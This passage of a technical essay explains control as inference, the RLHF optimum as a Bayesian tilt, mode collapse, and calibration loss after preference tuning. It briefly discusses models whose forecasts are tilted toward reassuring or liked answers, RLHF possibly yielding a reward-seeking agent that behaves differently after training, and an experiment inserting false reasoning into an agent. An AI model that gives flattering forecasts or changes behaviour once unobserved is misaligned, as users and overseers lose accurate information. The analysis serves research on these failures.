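Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains a general method called control as inference. It starts with a model of how actions change the state of the world. It then adds a yes-or-no variable O for each step, which is 1 if the step went well. The probability of this rises exponentially with the reward:

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

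Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. No reward can be above 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the results. The program conditions on O being 1 at every step and computes the probabilities of the actions. If all actions were equally likely initially, each course of events then has a probability proportional to its chance of happening times the exponential of its total reward.

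Gottwald and Braun explain that the success variable lets a program account for whether a goal is achievable. In the banquet example, Jeffrey's rule gave waiting outside a probability of 0.75. If the chance of success is proportional to the preference prior, waiting scores 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0565 and the kitchen scores 0.25, so the probability of waiting is only about 0.18.

### A gamble that looks better than it is

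Suppose an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.5. Before conditioning on success, the agent is equally likely to choose either.

| Outcome | Probability before | exp(reward) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, pays 1 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.15 |
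| Gamble, pays 5 | 0.05 | 148.41 | 7.42 | 0.80 |
| Gamble, pays 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The last column is the product divided by the total of 9.23. The agent now gambles with probability 0.85. If it gambles, it expects to win with probability 7.42 / 7.87, or 0.94, although the true chance is still 0.1. It expects to earn 4.17 on average but will actually average 0.57, which is less than the 0.75 it would average by choosing between the two actions by coin toss.

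Levine attributes the optimism to ordinary conditioning, which treats the agent as if it could influence the world's dynamics, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from the true dynamics. In this example, raising the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.94 increases the gamble's expected reward to 4.71. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two chances, 1.96 in natural-log units. Subtracting it leaves 2.76, well above the safe action's reward of 1.

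The remedy is to hold the world's probabilities fixed and let only the action probabilities π change. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its choices. If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, this quantity is

Σ π(a) [Q(a) − log π(a)] = log Z − D(π ‖ exp(Q) / Z)

where Z is the sum of exp(Q(a)) over the actions. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal, so the best π(a) is exp(Q(a)) / Z. Q is 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, which gives the safe action a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65), or 0.62. The agent still believes that a gamble wins one time in ten, and it earns 0.81 on average.

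Conditioning averages exp(reward) over good and bad luck, so one very good outcome can dominate the average, while the remedy averages the rewards first and then exponentiates. The difference is clearer when all rewards are divided by a temperature, with a lower temperature meaning stronger preferences.

| Temperature | Chance of gambling after conditioning | Believed chance of winning | Chance of gambling with the world held fixed |
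|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.9996 | 0.27 |

Levine shows that the remedy is itself a form of approximate inference, restricted to distributions that agree with the true dynamics. The result is still one joint distribution over actions and outcomes, in which preferences determine how likely each action is and beliefs determine how likely each outcome is given the action. So a single distribution can hold both, provided the algorithm is told which variables the agent controls.

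Later work calls the fault optimistic inference. In *What type of inference is planning?* (2024), Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues found that the usual kinds of inference are adequate for planning only where there is little randomness. As an alternative, they proposed the correction for uncertainty about actions that Nuijten and colleagues later built into active inference. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by inferring whole policies, each weighted by its expected return, so a single lucky run can't count in a policy's favour.

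### Sequence models that ask for a high score

Some engineers train sequence models, which include language models, on records of agents' past behaviour. The model learns to predict an agent's next action from the current state and the total reward, or return, that the agent went on to receive. To use the model as an agent, the engineers specify a high return and carry out the action it predicts. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example.

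In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed that this can fail however much data the model has. In their simplest test, one action always returns 1, while another returns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. If the data come from random choices, a third of the records with a return of 1 involve the bad action. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore picks the bad action a third of the time and averages −0.17. It correctly predicts the actions in those records, but the records leave out every time the bad action lost.

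Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably achieve a goal in this way only if conditioning on the goal leaves the world's transition probabilities unchanged. Their remedy, ESPER, has three stages:

- A network sorts the recorded runs into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help to predict what the world does next.
- A second network estimates the average return of each group.
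- The agent learns to predict actions from that average instead of from the return of a single run.

In the earlier example, an ideal sorting would put all the safe runs in a group labelled 1 and all the gambles, lucky or not, in a group labelled 0.5. A request for 1 would then always produce the safe action.

ESPER achieved the maximum average return of 1 in the gambling test, while the best return-conditioned model averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the return-conditioned model scored 0.57. ESPER also came close to the maximum in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglects one column. The size of its advantage there is unclear, because the paper gives the other model's best return as 0.8 in a table and no more than 0.2 in the text.

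Training the return-conditioned model on all five million available frames instead of 5% of them didn't help. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the world's dynamics, and its adversarial training can be unstable.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Besides being too optimistic about future luck, a model can draw false conclusions about facts that were settled before it acted. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who is told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert was told.

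The model correctly gives each box a probability of 0.5 and, once the expert has chosen, correctly predicts a prize. But if the model makes the choice itself by sampling from the same distribution, it still predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picks, even though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The mistake is to update on an action that carries no information. If θ is the location of the prize, the expert's choice a is evidence about θ because θ caused it. The model's choice has no such cause, so the model should treat it as an intervention, written do(a):

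P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model can still learn from what it sees in the box.

A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model mistakes its own choice for the expert's, that probability instead rises to 0.33, because the expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't.

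Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The self-deluding model settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs. The model that treated its actions as interventions explored more and ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.

Their remedy is to have an expert watch the model act. After each move, the expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the model for giving that move a low probability. What happens next still depends on the model's own move, so the model learns that its move wasn't evidence. The expert must be available throughout training. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from old records alone as an open problem, because a record can't show what would have happened if the expert had opened the other box.

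Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found that training a model on its own attempts can also help. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had a fixed solution, but the other five changed every game and only the experts knew the answer. The model flipped those five more or less blindly and then predicted that the padlock would open. They then trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. This brought its predictions of success closer to the truth, reducing the KL divergence between them from 1.39 to 0.18, but hardly changed how often it found the code, which went from 16.3% to 17.1%.

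They also describe a case in which conditioning makes a model too cautious. Players choose a red or a black card three times. Choosing black all three times pays 1, and starting with red pays 1 with probability one half, whatever the later choices. Among random players who win, two thirds started with red, because only a quarter of those who started with black chose it twice more. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with black only a third of the time, although after doing so it would always choose black twice more and win. If it retrains repeatedly on its own wins, the probability of starting with black rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

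Retraining on wins wouldn't fix the agent's choice in the gamble example, however, because the definition of success overvalues rare wins. With rewards shifted so that the largest is 0, the gamble counts as a success 10.6% of the time and the safe action only 1.8%. Repeatedly selecting successes would therefore make the agent gamble every time, even though new experience can correct mistaken forecasts.

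### Chosen and observed tokens

A language model's context contains its own tokens alongside those of users, documents and software tools. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat its own tokens as interventions and the others as observations. Ordinary next-token training doesn't distinguish between the two. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". In the model's context, the name then looks like it was written by someone who knew the answer, so the model may go on to generate text that supports the guess.

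*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some evidence that models rely on such text. Experimenters interrupted an agent's reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence claiming that, on a second look, its second-choice move was correct. They analysed 201 cases in which the agent eventually made a different move without the insertion. If the agent had given that eventual move a probability below 0.7, its top choice always switched to the inserted move. If the probability was 0.95 or more, its top choice still switched in 62.5% of cases. But it is reasonable to give some weight to a reported second look, and the agent hadn't written this one. The experiment therefore shows that agents trust the text in their reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead themselves.

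The same distinction determines where preferences can safely change a model's probabilities. Levine notes that the optimism disappears when each action has only one possible result. Writing a token is such an action, since adding "yes" to a reply always produces the reply with "yes" added. Preference fine-tuning can therefore raise the probability of replies that people like without requiring any false belief about luck.

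When a token comes from outside the model, reweighting its probability by reward can make the prediction wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of customers will thank a support agent for a certain reply and 60% will complain. If thanks have a reward of 1 and complaints 0, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward and rescaling raises the predicted chance of thanks to 64%. The customers haven't changed, so the forecast is now wrong. The same would happen to a predicted test result, share price or line of dialogue from a hostile witness.

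Prompting a model with a good outcome has a similar effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a prompt can condition only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond being there. The model should then give more probability to every situation that would produce the picture, which could include someone tampering with the camera.

RLHF mostly preserves the distinction, because it rewards the model's responses, not its predictions of the user's messages. But the same network computes the probabilities for both, so training the responses may also change the predictions. A response can also contain claims about the world. If a user asks whether a lump is likely to be cancer, "no" is part of a reply the model chooses, but a researcher may read the probability of "no" as a forecast. A preference for reassuring replies raises that probability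 without making cancer any less likely.

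## Preference fine-tuning as a Bayesian update, from 2022

Preference fine-tuning by RLHF with a KL penalty has a known best solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the answer's reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this is Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. The same formula can be used to recover the reward afterwards, but only by comparing the fine-tuned model with the reference model.

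### Reward without a penalty

Someone asks a model why their laptop has become slow. The model gives a probability of 0.60 to "the disk is failing", 0.30 to "too many programs are running" and 0.10 to "it has a virus". These probabilities are calibrated, so 60% of laptops that fit the description have a failing disk. Annotators like the second answer best because that problem costs nothing to fix, and the reward model gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0.

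Without a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward, which here is the probability that the model gives the programs answer. The reference model scores 0.30, and only a model that always gives the programs answer scores 1. Even if the disk answer had a reward of 0.999, the best model would never give it.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, because the optimum would put all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several if they tied. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

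### The tilted distribution

The KL penalty changes this optimum. For a single prompt, let π be the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, r(y) is the reward, and β, which acts as a temperature, sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the optimum in a few lines. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

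J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over the answers. Call its actual sum Z, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can only change the last term, which is smallest when π equals the tilted distribution π*. The divergence in that term measures how far the model is from this target, unlike the penalty in the original objective, which measures how far the model has moved from where it started.

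For the laptop question at β = 0.5, the programs answer gets a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, and the other two get a factor of 1. The products are 0.60, 2.22 and 0.10, and dividing them by their sum of 2.92 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03.

| | Disk | Programs | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.396 | 0.538 | 0.066 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.760 | 0.034 |
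| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.006 |

At β = 0.5, the reference model scores 0.30 on the full objective. A model that always blames the programs has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, so it scores 0.40. The tilted distribution has a reward of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.22, so it gets the highest possible score, 0.54.

The disk answer remains six times as likely as the virus answer in every row, because the two have the same reward. The tilt changes the relative probability of two answers only if people like one more than the other.

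### What the evidence is evidence of

Korbak and colleagues get the same result from Bayes' rule by conditioning on the success variable from control as inference. This again requires rewards of 0 or below. In their example, the reward r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

The laptop example fits this scheme after subtracting 1 from every reward. At β = 0.5, the programs answer then always succeeds, while each of the others succeeds with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. Success could mean that the user is satisfied. Suppose we draw answers from the reference model and discard those that don't satisfy the user. We keep all of the programs answers, which were 30% of the total, and 13.5% of the other 70%, or about 9.5% of the total. The programs answer makes up 76% of what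 we keep, so this procedure reproduces the tilted distribution without training.

So 0.76 is the correct probability that the model blamed too many programs, given that its answer satisfied someone. It isn't the probability that too many programs are the actual cause, because nobody has examined a laptop and they are still to blame in only 30% of cases. A forecaster who used the tilted probabilities would average an extra 0.68 bits of surprise per laptop, or 2.36 bits at β = 0.25. Korbak and colleagues want to keep a model's full distribution partly because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty. The tilted distribution avoids collapse, but its probabilities no longer measure uncertainty about the cause.

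A diagnostic test could justify the same shift. If a test result were 7.39 times as likely with too many programs as with either other cause, then 76% of laptops with that result would have too many programs. But the test can also come out the other way, and the prior is always the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. The same is true of satisfaction if we include the discarded answers. These make up about 61% of the total, and none of them gives too many programs as the cause, so the average is 0.39 × 0.76 + 0.61 × 0, or about 0.30, which is the original probability. Preference fine-tuning always conditions on satisfaction, so the probability moves in only one direction.

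The developer also chooses the strength of the evidence by setting β. A reward of 1 counts as odds of about 7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 55 to 1 at β = 0.25. In a real test, this ratio depends on how the test works. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on how to set β. *SuperHF* (2023) describes the model's optimality for the reward as the evidence, but that is the goal of training, and nobody has observed it.

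Rewards can still carry information about the world if the annotators have that information. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should represent the misconception without asserting it in half of its replies. Annotators who recognise the error will mark it down, and the tilt then makes the replies more accurate. Likewise, a technician who had opened the laptop could reward the true diagnosis. The formula is the same whether the reward reflects the technician's knowledge or the owner's wish for a cheap repair.

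Korbak and colleagues also connect their result to active inference, since both describe an agent as a distribution that should come close to a desired one. The divergence D(π ‖ π*) has the same form as the risk term in expected free energy, with π* as the preference prior. But unlike an ordinary preference prior, which a designer can specify independently of the agent's beliefs, π* includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor.

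### Recovering the reward from two models

Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

At β = 0.5, the tuned probabilities of the three laptop answers are 0.34, 2.53 and 0.34 times the reference probabilities. Multiplying the logarithms of these ratios by β gives −0.54, 0.46 and −0.54. Adding β log Z, which is 0.54, gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0.

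Someone who has only the two models doesn't know Z, because computing it requires the rewards. They can still tell that the programs answer has a reward 1 higher than the others, but rewards of 5, 6 and 5 would have produced the same tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimum if their difference depends only on the prompt. Comparing the models therefore can't show whether people like replies about laptops more than replies about printers. Measuring differences in reward this way also requires knowing β, since the ratios give only the reward divided by β.

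The missing constant doesn't matter for DPO. Its standard model of annotators says that they choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

so a reward difference of 1 means choosing the better answer 73% of the time. Only the difference appears, and β log Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace each reward with β times the log ratio of the two models and train the tuned model directly on annotators' choices. The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". More exactly, the reward lies in the comparison between the language model and its reference.

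### Why the tuned model alone is not enough

If the reference model is unknown, the tuned model π is compatible with almost any reward. For any distribution q that gives every answer some probability, tilting q by the reward β log(π/q) gives exactly π. Each pair of q and reward below produces the tuned probabilities of 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03 at β = 0.5, with the reward for the disk answer set to 0.

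| Beliefs (disk, programs, virus) | Rewards (disk, programs, virus) | Favourite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 1, 0 | Programs |
| 0.21, 0.76, 0.03 | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0.65, −0.90 | Programs |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0, −0.79, −0.90 | Disk |

The first row is the true history. In the second, the model has no preferences and is badly informed about laptops. In the last, the model was nearly certain before training that the programs were to blame, and training pushed it toward the disk answer. So we can't infer even the direction of the preference from the tuned model. Bolker's transformation also left an agent's probabilities uncertain, but only within limits. Here, any beliefs that rule nothing out are compatible with the tuned model.

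Records of real laptops would show that 0.76 is a poor forecast, but not whether the cause is a preference or bad training data. We can tell which from the reference model, since it has the probabilities from before the tilt.

The choice of reference model then determines what counts as belief. Developers normally use the model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so everything learned up to that point counts as belief. In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had no such model, so they made one by training on only the responses that annotators preferred. Their reference model had therefore already learned some of the annotators' preferences, which would not show up in the log ratio.

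### Wrong rewards and unfinished training

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. The target can be wrong because the reward model only approximates what people want, and people disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one early RLHF study and 72% in another. Dividing the reward by β and exponentiating it amplifies errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the answer's odds rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.25.

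Training can also stop before it reaches the target. The model's score then falls short of the best possible score by exactly β D(π ‖ π*), an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and also follows from the last line of the derivation. For example, training at β = 0.5 might stop when the programs answer has reached 0.54 and the others are at 0.40 and 0.07. The shortfall is only 0.06, but the reward difference recovered from the log ratios is now 0.5 instead of 1. This model would be optimal for the recovered reward, but treating that reward as the annotators' own would underestimate how strongly they felt.

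Rafailov and colleagues' experiments suggest that such shortfalls are common with reinforcement learning. They trained models to write positive film reviews in 22 runs with several methods and settings. DPO earned more reward for a given KL divergence from the starting model than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it. Korbak and colleagues mention that their account also doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of this KL divergence during RLHF.

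A model could have exactly the tilted probabilities without computing them by updating beliefs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* introduces the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which is that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on something. The paper calls this plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues high reward. Training might start with a model that predicts what a very helpful person would write, then keep only the part of the prediction that pursues goals. The two kinds of model could give the same replies during training but different ones later.

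### A target that has already collapsed

Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the cure for collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reply that the optimum is often close to collapse even with the penalty. They compare two answers in the tilted distribution:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

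With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two initially equally likely answers makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In the laptop example, the programs answer becomes more likely than the disk answer once β falls below 1.44, and its probability exceeds 0.999 at β = 0.1. Better algorithms would not prevent this concentration, because they would bring the model closer to the target distribution.

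*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It correctly proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and from this it concludes that the model can't collapse. But the proof allows probabilities so small that the answers would never appear in practice.

Another possible cause is the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimising D(π ‖ π*) lets a model ignore some of the good answers, and recommends an approximation to D(π* ‖ π), which penalises ignoring them. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the direction matters mainly for models too inflexible to match their target. A flexible model that fully minimises either divergence will match its target, however narrow that target is.

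One can also reverse the penalty to D(π_ref ‖ π), which changes the target. At β = 0.25, the programs answer then gets 0.84 instead of 0.96. But the target still nearly collapses onto that answer at low β. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that the other answers' combined probability can't exceed 0.7β in this example, which is 0.07% at β = 0.001.

If several answers have the same reward, the tilt preserves the original ratio of their probabilities whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number. In most, that number was 1, which the original model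 was already more likely to produce.

The theory explains why training didn't correct the bias toward 1, but it doesn't fully explain this result. The optimum should keep the original ratio, which favours 1, so any run that settled on 2 must have missed the optimum. Some of the collapse therefore came from the training process. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction about one way this can happen on harder tasks. If the network can't represent the ideal target, in which all valid answers keep their original proportions, lowering β pushes it toward a few valid answers that it can produce reliably.

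GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, gives a bonus to good but improbable answers. The bonus is β times the log of the ratio of the most likely good answer's probability to the answer's own, which makes all good answers equally probable in the target. In many of the runs with MARA, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative questions, another small model gave an average of 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer when trained with MARA, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 when trained with two standard algorithms.

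More variety doesn't make the probabilities better beliefs. If annotators had liked the disk and programs answers equally, ordinary fine-tuning at β = 0.5 would have given them probabilities of 0.66 and 0.33, keeping the true ratio of two to one. MARA would have given each 0.49. Equal probabilities help when someone wants ideas, but in a diagnosis they hide that failing disks are twice as common.

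## What preference fine-tuning does to calibration, 2022 to 2026

In the laptop example, preference fine-tuning made a calibrated model miscalibrated. Researchers have found similar miscalibration in real models since 2022. Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly, while post-trained models are often overconfident. Training on people's preferences is one cause, but rewarding correct answers can have the same effect.

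### The first comparisons

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models answered questions well, but that their probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were right.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got better results from Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the possible answers to each question with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. If the question is who the first US president was and (B) is George Washington, a probability of 0.9 for "(B)" counts as 90% confidence in that answer. Without the list, the model would split the probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".

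The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether their own answers were true or false. Without examples, the probability they gave to "true" stayed close to 50% for typical answers, but with examples it became reasonably well calibrated.

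They then ran a quick experiment on RLHF versions of the same models, which looked very miscalibrated. They suggested that reinforcement learning collapses a model's predictions toward whatever earns the most reward. But sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on three tests. This temperature, which is separate from β, flattens a distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

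Flattening can undo some kinds of damage but not others. The table applies it to the laptop question.

| | Disk | Programs | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sharpened (each probability to the power 2.5) | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Sharpened, then flattened | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tilted toward the programs answer at β = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Tilted, then flattened | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

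Sharpening exaggerates the differences between the model's original probabilities, so raising the temperature by the right amount restores them exactly. The tilt changes which answer is most likely, and no temperature can reverse that, because changing the temperature keeps the answers in the same order. Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated their models with a single temperature, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the answer probabilities. Their result doesn't rule out a bias toward particular answers, because pooled calibration measures can miss one. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

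OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so RLHF hadn't noticeably reduced the knowledge that these exams test. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that RLHF did hurt calibration.

Calibration can also differ widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't show what RLHF did to either.

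### Why predicting text produces calibration

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains their calibration as a side effect of reducing surprise.

Suppose that on some set of questions a model is 70% confident in its favourite answer but right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and rescaling would lower its confidence to 60%. This would reduce the model's average surprise per question by

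0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.033 bits

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based only on its confidence in its most probable answer would reduce its surprise. Training a base model consists of making changes that reduce surprise, so it should already have made any adjustment this simple. But correcting a small error, such as a confidence of 61% that should be 60%, reduces surprise by only 0.0003 bits, so a little miscalibration could easily remain.

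These adjustments have the same form as the tilt in preference fine-tuning. If a model is calibrated, a tilt that depends only on its confidence can't improve its predictions, but one based on outside information, such as what a technician saw inside the laptop, still could.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and theory only partly supports this assumption. The adjustment is also hard to learn unless the model can predict its own answer. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the network has to change the probability of the first token, which requires estimating how often each possible opening leads to Paris. This should be possible for a simple factual question, but much harder when the model works through a mathematics problem step by step, because its final answer depends on the steps in between.

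Nakkiran and colleagues tested this part of the explanation with five Qwen2.5 base models. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. Models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated. The worst results came from step-by-step answers and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

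The explanation also covers only calibration to the training text, including its errors. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on that test, but they gave their models a list of options that included the correct answer.

### Confidence in a meaning

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if the most common meaning is right on 70% of the questions where the model's confidence in it is 0.7, and likewise at every other confidence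 level.

A program compared the final answers for most mathematics questions. For the others, a second language model extracted the answers and, where necessary, judged whether they meant the same thing. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

They ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained five examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

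Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they gave short answers or full sentences. More capable models weren't noticeably better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured it on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

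The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition-level problems.

| | Base, full sentence | Post-trained, full sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.024 | 0.504 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

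For full-sentence answers, post-training raised the error from about 0.02 to about 0.5. A model that gave the same answer every time and was right on half the questions would have an error of 0.5.

For step-by-step answers, the post-trained models had lower calibration error than the base models. Base models are underconfident on these problems because their attempts often end in different answers, so the most common answer may appear in only 60% of the samples. If that answer is nearly always right, 60% confidence is far too low. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models tend to be overconfident on the same problems. Post-training therefore seems to have raised confidence past the correct level but left it closer to that level than before.

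### One model at three stages

Post-training combines several methods, so the Qwen3 errors don't show which one is responsible. To find out, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Other developers had made the two fine-tuned versions.

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised version were better calibrated. The supervised and DPO versions differ only in the preference step, so this is the most direct evidence that preference fine-tuning itself harms calibration. But it comes from one family of models and one method, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

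The result is consistent with the theory. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both reduce surprise, which is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probabilities they actually hold. Stating accurate probabilities for the answers doesn't minimise DPO's loss. In theory, then, nothing in DPO training would keep a model calibrated, although the model wouldn't necessarily become miscalibrated.

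*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more of them. LLaVA's fine-tuning is supervised training on example answers, with no preference data. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning doesn't reliably damage calibration, although the results vary too much to show that it is harmless.

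A developer who keeps the base model can still use its calibration. For example, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing the tuned model's parameters.

### A reward for being right

Fine-tuning can cause miscalibration even when it rewards only the truth, rather than things people happen to like, such as cheap repairs or confident prose.

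Suppose that a technician opens every laptop and gives a reward of 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The model sees only the owner's description, which is the same each time, and the three causes are as common as before. If the model gives the disk, programs and virus answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average reward is

0.6q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.1q₃

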